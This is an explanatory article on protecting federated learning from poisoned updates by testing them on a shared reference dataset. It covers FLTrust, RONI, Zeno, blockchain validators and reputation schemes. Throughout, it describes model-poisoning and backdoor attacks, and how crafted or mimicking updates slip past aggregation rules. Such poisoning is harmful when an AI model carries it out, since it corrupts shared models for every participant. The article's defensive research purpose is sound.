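# Using a Trusted Shared Reference Dataset to Validate Model Updates in Collaborative Training

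## Poisoned updates and the case for a reference dataset

In collaborative training, several parties contribute to training one machine-learning model. In its best-known form, federated learning, each party keeps its own data and sends only changes to the model. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some users of federated learning: Google for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard, WeBank for predicting credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies for drug discovery. Because nobody can inspect the data behind a contribution, any party can send a change that damages the model for everyone. One defence is to keep a small set of trusted examples, the reference dataset, and test each proposed change on it before accepting it.

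### One round of training

A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on examples. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard procedure, which runs in rounds. The server picks some of the participants and sends them the current parameters. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a few passes and sends back its update, which is the new parameters minus the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the old parameters, and the next round starts from the result.

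The average gives more weight to participants with more data. If participant *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* training examples and sends the update *u*ₖ, then

new model = old model + (*n*₁/*n*)·*u*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)·*u*₂ + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*)·*u*ₖ

with one term for every participant in the round. Any rule that combines the updates into one change is an aggregation rule, and this weighted mean is the usual one where nobody expects an attack.

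Averaging is also easy to hijack. Take a model with a single parameter and three participants with equal amounts of data. Honest updates of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 average to 1.0. The third participant can change the average to −10 by sending −32.2 instead, since (1.0 + 1.2 − 32.2)/3 = −10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates using any fixed, nonzero weights, one participant who knows the other updates can make the result any vector. A participant who doesn't know them can still largely control the result by multiplying its update by a large factor.

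A cap on the size of updates would stop the crude version of the attack, but not an attacker who sends −1 instead, which looks much less strange and still drags the average down to 0.4. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few bad updates of moderate size are hard to detect and can still reduce the model's accuracy considerably.

### The attacker

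*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) described an attacker that later work has largely kept. The attacker controls some of the participants, either by breaking into genuine ones or by registering fake ones. It can coordinate them and send anything in their names, but it doesn't control the server. The literature calls such participants "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for components that may fail in any way, including maliciously.

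The share of participants the attacker controls matters a lot. Fang and colleagues assume it is less than half. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fifty papers on defences, reports that 20 percent is a common benchmark. How hard it is to control 20 percent depends on who the participants are. Cross-device training can involve anything from thousands to billions of phones, of which a tiny fraction takes part in each round, and hijacking a fifth of all those phones would be a large operation. Cross-silo training involves at most a hundred or so organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. If four hospitals train a model together, two dishonest ones make up half.

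The attacker always knows the data and models of the participants it controls. It may also know the aggregation rule, since an operator may publish the rule to gain participants' trust. In the worst case, it also sees every honest participant's data and update. Fang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic for federated learning but use it to estimate an upper bound on the damage.

An attacker can make a poisoned update in two ways. The first is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples and then trains as instructed. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a participant who labels every apple a banana. The second is to skip the training and craft the update directly. Crafting is at least as powerful, because the attacker can directly send any update that poisoned data would produce.

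An attacker may want to cause general damage, so that the model makes mistakes on all kinds of input, or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark study of poisoning attacks and defences, mention a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A model with a backdoor performs normally on clean inputs, so ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the attack. Targeted attacks like this may also need fewer malicious participants than general damage does, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out, because the attacker wants a narrower result.

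### Comparing updates with one another

The first generation of defences replaced the mean with something harder to push around. These rules use no information besides the updates themselves.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the participants' proposed values for each parameter separately. In the three-number example, the median of 1.0, 1.2 and −32.2 is 1.0, so the attack has almost no effect.

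The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server discards a fixed, equal share of the values from the top and bottom, then averages the rest. Yin and colleagues, who analysed both rules, require the share cut from each end to be at least the share of malicious participants and below one half.

Krum, a method from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. With *n* participants, of whom at most *f* are malicious, the server sums the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It applies the update with the smallest total and ignores the rest. If the server instead chose the update closest to *all* the others, several attackers could send extreme values to shift the centre of the group, and another could send an update at the shifted centre and have it selected. Krum's guarantee holds if 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so ten participants can include at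 most three attackers.

All of these rules need an honest majority, as does any other rule based only on the submitted updates. Suppose ten participants send updates, five close to +1 and five close to −1. The server receives the same ten numbers whether the first five or the second five are honest, so a rule based only on those numbers gives the same answer in both cases, and in at least one of them the answer is far off. An attacking majority is worse, because a rule that selects the largest cluster will then select the attackers' updates.

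*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how protection weakens as the share of attackers approaches one half. It divides the squared distance between an aggregation rule's output and the true average of the honest updates by the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. With *f* attackers among *n* participants, the worst case of this ratio is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for any rule. This lower bound is 1/8 with one attacker among ten participants and 2 with four. With five attackers, the worst-case ratio has no finite bound.

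*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) shows the limit in a test with four participants, two of them malicious and acting together. The median and the trimmed mean did no better than the undefended mean. Krum, set up for a single attacker, did recover, even though half the participants were hostile and its guarantee didn't apply. It would be a mistake to rely on this, because with four participants and *f* set to 1, Krum scores each update by its distance to just one neighbour. Two attackers who sent identical updates would each score zero, the best possible score, and Krum would pick one of them.

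### Honest but unusual data

The other weakness of these rules shows up with no attacker present. It concerns how the data differ from one participant to another.

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each participant's examples are in effect a random draw from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues define this in terms of the loss. If examples are assigned to participants at random, the loss on any one participant's data will on average equal the loss on all the data. Otherwise, the data are non-IID, and one participant's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Federated data are nearly always non-IID. For example, a phone holds one person's messages, and a children's hospital sees few strokes.

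Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for Krum under the assumption that honest updates are IID. Honest updates then cluster, so distance from the cluster is reasonable grounds for suspicion. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses a toy example to show that Krum and the median can fail without this assumption. An odd number of honest participants each hold +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, so the true average is about 0. Krum and the median both return whichever value one more participant holds and ignore the other half of the data.

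They then tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with twenty participants, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. When the data were non-IID, plain averaging reached 98.75 percent accuracy, while the two robust rules, Krum and the median, reached 89.90 and 80.36 percent. With IID data, all three scored above 97 percent. In effect, the models trained with the robust rules had learned the common digits and ignored the rare ones. MNIST is an easy dataset, and Khan and colleagues complain that it makes defences look better than they should, so a failure there is more telling.

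An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In the "mimic" attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious participant copies the update of one honest participant, so that update is counted several times. No filter can identify the copies by their content, because they are identical to a genuine update. With five attackers among twenty-five participants and non-IID data, accuracy fell to 64 percent with the median and 37 percent with Krum, but stayed near 93 percent with plain averaging, which has no protection against malicious updates.

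Their remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in small random groups, and passes the group averages to Krum or the median. The averages resemble one another more than single updates do, which helps the server tolerate unusual data. But one malicious member corrupts its whole group's average: if 20 percent of the participants are malicious and the groups are pairs, up to 40 percent of the pairs can be bad. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) also criticizes this family of fixes because they add computation and can lower the share of attackers that a rule can withstand.

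The formula of Bareilles and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The worst-case error is a multiple of the honest updates' spread, and non-IID data make that spread large. An attacker can more easily hide a malicious update among honest ones that already differ widely, and Fang and colleagues crafted updates that defeat Krum even when the majority of participants are honest.

### Evidence from outside the updates

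Cao and colleagues trace these failures to one cause, the lack of a "root of trust". From the server's perspective, any participant could be malicious, so it has no trusted reference for judging their updates. Comparing the updates with each other can show that they fall into two groups, but not which group is honest or whether both are.

Settling that requires outside information, though perhaps not much. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops the statistical version of the argument for a large dataset in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine. If α is one half or less, no method can be sure of finding the right answer, for the same reason as with the ten participants above. A method can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to correct. A small number of verified points is then enough to pick out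 the right one, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The paper calls this the semi-verified model.

The candidates on the 2016 list were rough, so even choosing the best one could leave a noticeable error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) looks for lists that contain a much more accurate candidate.

The logic carries over to collaborative training, but the theorems need some care. They assume that the verified points come from the distribution the learner wants to learn, and that a non-negligible share of the untrusted data does too. A reference dataset that is untampered but unlike the participants' data meets the first condition poorly. The validator (whoever computes the scores) also needs an extra step, because it holds trusted examples but has to judge updates. It can either measure how an update changes the model's error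 on the examples, or compute its own update from them and check whether the participants' updates point the same way, as FLTrust does.

An older objection is that sharing data requires too much communication and computation. Blanchard and colleagues considered having all the machines agree on a sample of data and each compute the training step from it, but rejected the idea because sending the data around and repeating the work would "defeat the entire purpose of distributing the work". That seems right for a full training batch on every machine. The objection is much weaker for a few hundred examples used only for checking, because running a finished model on a small test set takes far less computation than training it.

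### Reject On Negative Impact

The practice of testing contributions on held-out examples is older than federated learning and comes from spam filtering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail its users receive, so anyone who can email them can contribute training data. In the "dictionary attack", the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail. Using a word list taken from Usenet and controlling only 1 percent of the training messages, the attack made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate messages.

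Their defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. To test an email, the defender draws a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50 from mail it already has. It trains the filter with and without the suspect email and counts how many more test messages the filter gets wrong when the email is included. It averages the result over five random draws and rejects the email if the increase is large. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack email and raised no false alarms, although the trial was small (120 ordinary spam messages) and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary.

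RONI failed against a second attack, called the "focused attack". The attacker wants to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and fills spam with words likely to occur in that email. The harm falls almost entirely on that email, which isn't in the test set, so the filter's test score hardly changes.

Fang and colleagues extended the method from training examples to updates in 2019. The server computes the model with and without a given update and compares the two on a validation dataset. This takes less computation than the original method, because the participant has already done the training and the server only has to combine and test. This version has the same blind spot, because a backdoor affects a model in roughly the same way as the focused attack affected the spam filter, and the validator cannot measure the damage if the reference dataset contains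 no triggered inputs.

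## What "shared" and "trusted" mean for a reference dataset

In RONI and its later version for updates, one party holds the test examples, and everyone else has to trust the scores it reports. Phone users may not mind this if that party is Google, but four banks training a fraud model together probably would, because the bank holding the examples could reject a rival's update and nobody could prove the decision wrong. A reference dataset doesn't have to be held by only one party, though, and who holds it affects who can compute, check and corrupt the scores.

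| Arrangement | Who can compute a score | Who can check it | Who could corrupt the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the server holds the set | The server | Nobody else, unless the server discloses the set or proves the score cryptographically | The server's operator, or anyone who breaks in |
| Every participant holds an identical copy | Any participant that has the update | Any participant that has the update | Whoever assembles or distributes the set; after that, each participant can alter only its own copy |
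| Participants pool contributions into one set | Whoever receives the pool | Anyone else with the same pool | Any contributor, through its own share, and whoever assembles the pool |
| Rotating validators each hold a private set | The validators on duty | Nobody, because other validators have different examples | Each validator, but only its own set |
| Validators sample a public training corpus | Anyone with the corpus and the list of samples | Anyone with the corpus and the list of samples | Whoever can add to or edit the corpus, and whoever controls the sampling |

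### Computing, checking and deciding

The server-only arrangement, which Cao and colleagues chose for FLTrust, is easy to set up if the operator already has suitable data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a provider trains the first stage of an image model on clean data and then lets participants fine-tune it. The provider keeps 1,000 of the clean images, 100 from each class, to score updates. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists other sources, such as data the institution owns or a few samples that people contribute with explicit consent and the operator checks by hand. None of these involves collecting the participants' private training data.

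Participants can't check the scores when the reference dataset is private. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) describes a server that tests updates on a private validation set, pays for the good ones and rejects the rest. A participant whose update fails can't tell whether the server's operator rejected it fairly or to avoid paying.

Cryptography can help when a reference dataset must stay private. *Proof of Federated Learning* (2019) considers a customer whose test data are too sensitive to share, and trainers who don't want competitors to copy their model. Its protocol computes the model's predictions and compares them with the correct labels without revealing the test data or the model, and other nodes can use it to verify the accuracy. Those nodes still have to trust that the hidden test data are good.

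Having rotating validators hold private datasets distributes power but leaves the scores just as hard to check. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) makes this criticism of VBFL and LBFL, two systems that record validators' votes on a blockchain, a ledger that many nodes copy and extend under common rules. Everyone can see how a validator voted, but nobody else has the data behind the vote. A validator that lies risks only its reputation, which a large enough group of colluding validators can protect. Pooling contributions would give everyone the same examples, but a malicious contributor could then write part of the test. A public corpus suits open training of language models, provided that nobody can manipulate which examples are sampled.

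Someone may also be able to check a score without having a say in the decision. In *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain*, Zhang, Hua and Qian (2023) leave the decision to a committee of auditors. A participant who doubts a neighbour's update can ask the auditors to test it on public validation data, and the update fails if accuracy drops a lot. At least two thirds of the auditors must sign the result. Because the data are public, an outsider with the update could in principle repeat the test, but only the committee's result counts. The design assumes that attackers control less than a third of the auditors.

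A score is recomputable if someone else can repeat the test and get the same number. That person needs the model before the update, the update, the reference examples and the exact scoring procedure, including any random choices. A shared reference dataset supplies only the examples, and malicious participants receive them too, so they can test an update on their own copy before sending it.

### Three meanings of "trusted"

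People who call a reference dataset trusted may mean that its labels are correct, that nobody has altered it since the participants agreed on it, or that its examples represent the task. Any of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

A reference dataset of a thousand road-sign photographs can be flawed in one respect and sound in others. If an annotator labelled some speed-limit signs as stop signs, updates that read those signs correctly will be marked wrong on them, even if the file is unaltered and the mix of signs is realistic. If an insider swaps fifty photographs for equally typical, correctly labelled ones that the insider's own model has memorised, the labels and the mix are still good, but the file has been altered and the insider's updates will score better than they should. If all the photographs were taken on sunny days, the test will show little about how well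 a model reads signs in the rain, even if the labels are correct and the file is unaltered.

The three claims also need different kinds of evidence. A few people can check a few hundred labels by hand. Participants can detect alterations by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents. Representativeness is harder to establish because it depends on the participants' data, which federated learning is designed to keep private.

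*XFED* (2026) shows that a reference dataset can do harm just by being unrepresentative. The experiment ran FLTrust on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and varied the share of reference examples that came from a single class. As that share rose, the model became less accurate even without an attack, and an attack by 20 percent of the participants did more damage. The other experiments in *XFED* fix the share at 0.1, where FLTrust withstood the existing attacks, so their FLTrust results were obtained with a favourable reference dataset.

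### T-BFL: every node runs the same test

*Trustworthy Blockchain-Assisted Federated Learning* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes T-BFL, a system with no central server. According to Abed and colleagues, every node tests each peer's update on the same public dataset. The quality of a node's model determines its reputation.

When a node combines its peers' updates, it weights each update according to that peer's reputation. Reputation also acts as a stake on the blockchain, adjusting how hard it is for a node to win the right to add the next block of records. A bad reference dataset could therefore affect both the model and control of the blockchain.

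The common dataset makes verification possible. If node A reports a low score for node B's update, node C can test the update on its own copy and compare the results. C doesn't have to trust A or B, only its own data and software.

The step from test results to weights can be as simple as keeping count. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, use a public benchmark of 5,000 images and a fully specified rule. The system keeps a count of passes, *a*, and a count of failures, *b*, for each participant, and both start at 1. After every round, it reduces both counts by 5 percent, so that old evidence fades, and adds 1 to *a* or *b* depending on the latest result. The participant's reputation is *r* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *n*ₖ training examples and reputation *r*ₖ, participant *k* gets the weight

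*n*ₖ·*r*ₖ / (*n*₁·*r*₁ + *n*₂·*r*₂ + …)

where the sum covers everyone in the round. Everybody starts with a reputation of 0.5. One pass raises it to 0.67 and one failure lowers it to 0.33. After ten rounds, a participant that always passed has 0.94 and one that always failed has 0.06, so with equal amounts of data the first has about fourteen times the weight of the second.

Real participants are less consistent. In a trial where a fifth of the nodes were unreliable and failed 40 percent of the time, the reputations of reliable and unreliable nodes took about 50 of the 100 rounds to separate. Until then the method did about as well as plain averaging, so reputation gives little protection against damage early in training.

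Zhu and colleagues tested T-BFL under a poisoning attack on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that it was up to 56.12 percent more accurate than traditional blockchain-assisted federated learning and reached a target accuracy up to 8.6 times faster. These best-case figures measure the whole system, not the shared dataset alone. T-BFL also optimises how nodes divide their energy between training, communication and maintaining the blockchain, which may explain part of the speed-up.

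Jia and colleagues compare their method more directly with one that uses a server-held dataset, FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, with 20 percent of participants malicious, their method reached 72.6 percent accuracy and FLTrust reached 73.1 percent. The two methods also score updates differently, and the figures don't come from repeated trials, so the half-point gap means little. Still, in this test, replacing the server's private dataset with a public one didn't lower accuracy much.

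T-BFL needs a suitable public dataset. Abed and colleagues object that a group of hospitals can't assume one exists, because the records that would form it can't leave the hospitals.

### TPFed: learning and testing on the same examples

TPFed (trust-free personalized decentralized federated learning) uses public reference data to transfer knowledge as well as to test it. Each participant keeps a model fitted to its own data. Participants exchange their models' outputs on reference examples instead of model updates, and each trains its model partly to imitate the outputs of selected peers. This is called knowledge distillation, and it lets participants learn from one another without revealing their models or private data.

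Participants can use the same outputs to judge the quality of a peer's model by checking how well it handles the reference examples. They can also use them to detect forgery. Participants publish short codes that indicate how similar their models are, and a malicious participant can forge a code to get chosen as a peer, but its outputs won't match the similarity it claimed.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, TPFed reached 52.95 percent accuracy, compared with 42.10 percent when participants trained alone. Removing the check on outputs lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, more than removing either of the other two ways of choosing peers did. Malicious participants had little effect when they made up 20 or 40 percent of the total. But they attacked by periodically resetting their models to random values, which almost any accuracy test would catch.

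TPFed's reference dataset is shared only in a loose sense. The participants all draw from one public repository, but their subsets don't overlap. Two honest participants can therefore rate the same peer differently, and neither can reproduce the other's rating without knowing which examples the other used.

### When honest nodes disagree

Even a small difference between copies of the dataset can change whether a node accepts an update. Suppose nodes A and B each hold what they believe is the same set of 100 examples, but three labels differ. The current model's answers to those three match A's labels, and it gets 90 right on A's copy but 87 on B's. An update then switches the three answers to B's labels and also corrects two unrelated mistakes. The number of correct answers falls from 90 to 89 on A's copy but rises from 87 to 92 on B's. If the rule is to reject any update that lowers accuracy,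 A rejects this one and B accepts it.

In general, if *d* of *n* examples have different labels on two nodes, the nodes' measured changes in accuracy can differ by up to 2*d*/*n*, or six percentage points here, because the same example can count as a loss on one copy and a gain on the other. Late in training, when a typical update may change accuracy by a fraction of a point, three bad labels could affect many decisions. If each node combines the updates for itself, A and B now have different models, so their later scores will differ even more.

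Neither node has misreported its results, and repeating the tests won't reveal which copy is right. Comparing hashes would show that the copies differ, and a hash agreed on at the start would show which copy had changed. A and B don't have a shared dataset until they make that comparison.

Identical copies can also give different scores if the test involves random choices. *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Ma, Cao and Xiong, 2021) describes a system for organisations such as banks, in which one node proposes the scores and all the others repeat the calculation, accepting the proposal only if their results match. Beforehand, the participants agree on how to measure quality and on a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The seed determines which participants are grouped together, and all members of a group get the same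 score. With nine participants in three groups, one seed might put a bank with two good partners and another might put it with two bad ones, which would change its score even though its update and the test data stayed the same.

Even when nodes agree on a seed, rounding can make their results differ. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest nodes can get losses that differ in the last few digits. A rule that requires an exact match would then wrongly flag an honest node as dishonest.

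Nodes can reach the same decision by all acting on one reported score, which becomes official once enough of them have confirmed it. A node confirms the score if its own result is within a tolerance of, say, 0.0001. If each node acted on its own result instead, one might get +0.00001 and another −0.00001 near the acceptance threshold, and they would make opposite decisions. Rounding the scores would only move this problem to the rounding boundaries. With an official score, a dishonest validator can still shift a borderline result, but only by the tolerance.

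Sampling causes much larger differences than rounding. In Jia and colleagues' system, at least three evaluators test each update on separate parts of the benchmark and decide by majority vote. Any two evaluators agreed 82 percent of the time. Their votes can still be checked because a public schedule determines which examples each evaluator uses. The benefit of voting is less clear. If each evaluator is wrong 15 percent of the time, the formula in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* guarantees only that a majority of three has an error rate of at most 16.9 percent, which is no better than a single evaluator's.

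### When everyone agrees on a wrong dataset

Now suppose that all the nodes hold the same 100 handwritten digits and the hashes match, but all ten sevens are labelled "one". A malicious participant sends an update that makes the model classify sevens as ones, which can raise the measured accuracy by as much as ten percentage points. Honest updates that train the model to recognise sevens lower the measured accuracy. Every node that repeats the tests gets the same scores. Under a reputation system like T-BFL's, the attacker's updates would gain weight in the model and the honest participants' updates would lose it.

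Extra validators don't help here, because they all use the same faulty labels. If they used separate datasets, an error in one needn't appear in the others. In a test of TPFed, 60 percent of the participants replaced part of their reference data with distorted or adversarial examples, and accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

Someone has to look at other data to find an error that every copy contains. If the shared dataset contains only adult brain scans, a children's hospital may notice that its updates keep failing the common test while improving results for its own patients. But it can't show those patients' scans to the other hospitals as evidence, and an attacker whose updates had rightly failed could make the same claim.

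## Scoring an update by its effect on the loss

A validator with a sound reference dataset still needs a rule for turning test results into decisions. The most direct approach is to apply an update and check whether the model does better on the reference examples. Methods that do this differ in how they measure improvement and in whether they test an update alone or mixed with others. They also need a way to decide how many updates to discard.

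### Aggregating with and without an update

Fang and colleagues adapted a method from RONI that uses the aggregation rule to build two models, one with the update being tested (model A) and one without it (model B). In error-rate-based rejection, the update's score is A's error rate on the reference dataset minus B's, so a positive score means that including the update made the model worse. The server scores every participant's update, drops the *c* updates with the highest scores and aggregates the rest. Loss-based rejection works the same way but uses the loss instead of the error rate. The server has to know or guess *c*, an upper bound on the number of attackers.

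They tested both versions on MNIST with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The model was logistic regression, and the reference dataset was 100 examples drawn at random from the test set. The table gives the final model's error rate under attack. They tested Krum against an attack designed for it, and the other two rules against an attack designed for the trimmed mean.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-rate-based rejection | Loss-based rejection | Dropping what either test drops |
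|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Loss-based rejection completely countered the attack on the trimmed mean and the median. It helped Krum little, and error-rate-based rejection made the median perform worse than it did with no rejection. Rejection can increase the error because the server may drop honest updates. For example, when the trimmed mean faced the attack designed for Krum, loss-based rejection raised its error from 0.15 to 0.18. The test conditions also favoured rejection, because the reference examples came from the same test set that was used to measure the final error.

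The poor result for Krum probably comes from testing updates through the aggregation rule. The attack on Krum makes the malicious updates nearly identical. If the server leaves out the one that Krum selected, Krum selects a near-copy, so models A and B are almost the same. Leaving out an honest update usually doesn't change Krum's choice. Nearly all the scores are therefore close to zero, and ranking the updates by score does little to identify the malicious ones.

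A simpler explanation for the gap between the two kinds of rejection is that, with 100 reference examples, the error rate can only change in steps of 0.01. One update out of 100 barely changes the combined model, so A and B will often make the same prediction on every example. Many updates will therefore tie at zero, but the server still has to drop 20.

An update can change the loss without changing any of the model's answers. Fang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which for one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If an update lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.6, the model still gives the right answer, so the error rate stays the same, but the loss on that example rises from 0.36 to 0.51. Small shifts like this on many examples can reveal a harmful update long before the model starts making mistakes.

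### Zeno's score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, test each update separately, so near-copies can't hide one another's effects. Their participants send gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so the server subtracts it to make the loss fall. (The updates in the earlier formulas were changes to add, so the sign is reversed here.) With current parameters *x*, an update *u* gets the score

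*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − γ*u*) − ρ‖*u*‖²

where *f* is the average loss on a few reference examples, γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ‖*u*‖² is the sum of the squares of the update's entries. The difference between the first two terms is the amount by which the update lowers the loss. The last term is a penalty on large updates, whose strength depends on the small positive constant ρ. Xie and colleagues include it because a faulty update does less harm if it is small, and honest updates can cancel it more easily.

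Take a model with one parameter and the loss *f*(*x*) = *x*²/2, which is lowest at 0. The parameter is currently 10, so the loss is 50 and the correct gradient is 10. Let γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001.

| Update *u* | New parameter | New loss | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| 190 | −9 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 36.1 | −26.6 |
| −10 | 11 | 60.5 | −10.5 | 0.1 | −10.6 |

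Updates of 10 and 190 lower the loss equally, even though 190 jumps past the minimum. Without the penalty, they would get the same score. The penalty doesn't rule out every large step, because an update of 100 takes the parameter straight to 0 and scores 40, well above the honest update.

The server ranks the *m* updates by score and averages the *m* − *b* best, where *b* must be at least the number of faulty updates. If the three updates in the table came from three participants and the server set *b* to 1, it would drop 190 and average 10 and −10 to zero, so the model wouldn't move. With *b* set to 2, it would keep only the honest update.

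### What the convergence theorem promises

Zeno's theorem says that training makes progress even if all but one of the participants are faulty. More precisely, it bounds the average squared size of the true gradient over *T* rounds, which is near zero when the model has settled at a point where small changes no longer help. The bound has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* and another that doesn't shrink however long training runs. With *q* faulty participants, the permanent part is proportional to

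(*b* − *q* + 1)(*m* − *q*)/(*m* − *b*)²

multiplied by the variance of the honest gradients. For 20 participants, 8 of them faulty, this factor is 0.08 if the server drops exactly 8 updates and 0.94 if it drops 12. Being too cautious is therefore expensive, because the server averages fewer honest updates and more of their noise remains.

The central step of the proof compares the server's ranking of all updates with a ranking of only the honest ones. Adding faulty updates to the honest ranking can't lower the score at any position. The server keeps no more updates than there are honest participants, so every update it keeps scores at least as well as the honest update that would have held the same position. A faulty update can therefore be kept only if it appears at least as useful as an honest one.

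If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the average of several updates gives a loss no higher than the average of their separate losses. Neural network losses are not convex, so two updates can each lead to a low loss while their average leads to a high one. The proof covers this case by making ρ large enough to offset the curvature. But Xie and colleagues advise using a small ρ in practice, because a large one makes the score less sensitive to whether the update lowers the loss.

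The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that honest gradients have limited variance and are correct on average, and that the reference loss equals the true loss on average. It also assumes that the server draws fresh test samples every round, after the updates have arrived, so that nobody can tailor an update to them. A fixed shared reference dataset doesn't meet this condition, but *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) found that testing on a random subset makes tailoring harder.

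Xie and colleagues' conclusion that a single test sample per round is enough is doubtful. They draw it from the theorem because the variance of the reference loss doesn't appear in the bound. But the proof averages over possible test samples as if they didn't affect which updates the server keeps, when in fact they determine the ranking. Suppose half of all examples have the loss (*x* − 10)²/2 and the other half (*x* + 10)²/2. The best compromise is *x* = 0, where the average loss is 50. A faulty update that moves the model to 10 raises the average loss to 100. But if the server tests it on one example, half the time the measured loss drops from 50 to 0, and the faulty update ranks above the honest ones.

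A second result covers participants whose local data differ, but it assumes that the server knows the whole dataset. Xie and colleagues consider volunteer computing, where a coordinator holds all the data and gives participants different portions, so the result doesn't apply to federated learning. Even when the server knows all the data, the permanent error also includes a term proportional to *b*/*m*, the share of participants dropped, because rejecting an update also excludes the data behind it.

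### Tests with malicious majorities

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 20 participants, of whom 8 or 12 were faulty. The server tested every update on just four samples in each round. In one set of runs, the faulty participants trained on wrong labels, with each label from 0 to 9 replaced by 9 minus that label. In another, they sent negative gradients, all copied from one faulty participant.

Models learned as fast with Zeno as with plain averaging when no participants were faulty. When 8 participants used wrong labels, Zeno performed about as well as Krum, and when 12 did, it performed much better than the mean, the median or Krum. When 12 sent negative gradients, Zeno was the only method whose training didn't collapse.

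Plain averaging did surprisingly well when 8 of the 20 participants were faulty. In the negative-gradient case, if every honest gradient is roughly *g* and every faulty one is −*g*, the average is (12 − 8)*g*/20 = 0.2*g*, which still points in the right direction. With 12 faulty participants, the average is −0.2*g*, and the model gets worse every round. The runs with 12 faulty participants are therefore better evidence for Zeno than the runs with 8, which don't test a defence very hard. However, the faulty participants in these runs didn't try to pass Zeno's test, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who did.

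Zeno also made reasonable progress when participants held different data, while the other methods, especially Krum, did much worse. In these experiments, as in the theory, the server had access to the whole dataset.

### How many updates to keep

Zeno and the method from Fang and colleagues both require someone to choose how many updates to drop. Later methods try to infer this number from the scores.

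In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), each participant's loss is computed on the server's reference data, and the server splits the participants into a low-loss and a high-loss group. It uses 2-means clustering, which starts with the lowest and highest losses as the two centres and assigns every other participant to the nearer one. The server then averages the updates from the low-loss group. On CIFAR-10, with IID data and 5 of 10 participants malicious, accuracy stayed between 64.9 and 65.5 percent under three kinds of attack, compared with 67.0 percent without an attack. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the best Krum scores, did equally well on CIFAR-10 when given the number of attackers. But on MNIST with flipped labels, its accuracy fell to 49.8 percent, compared with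 98.4 percent for clustering.

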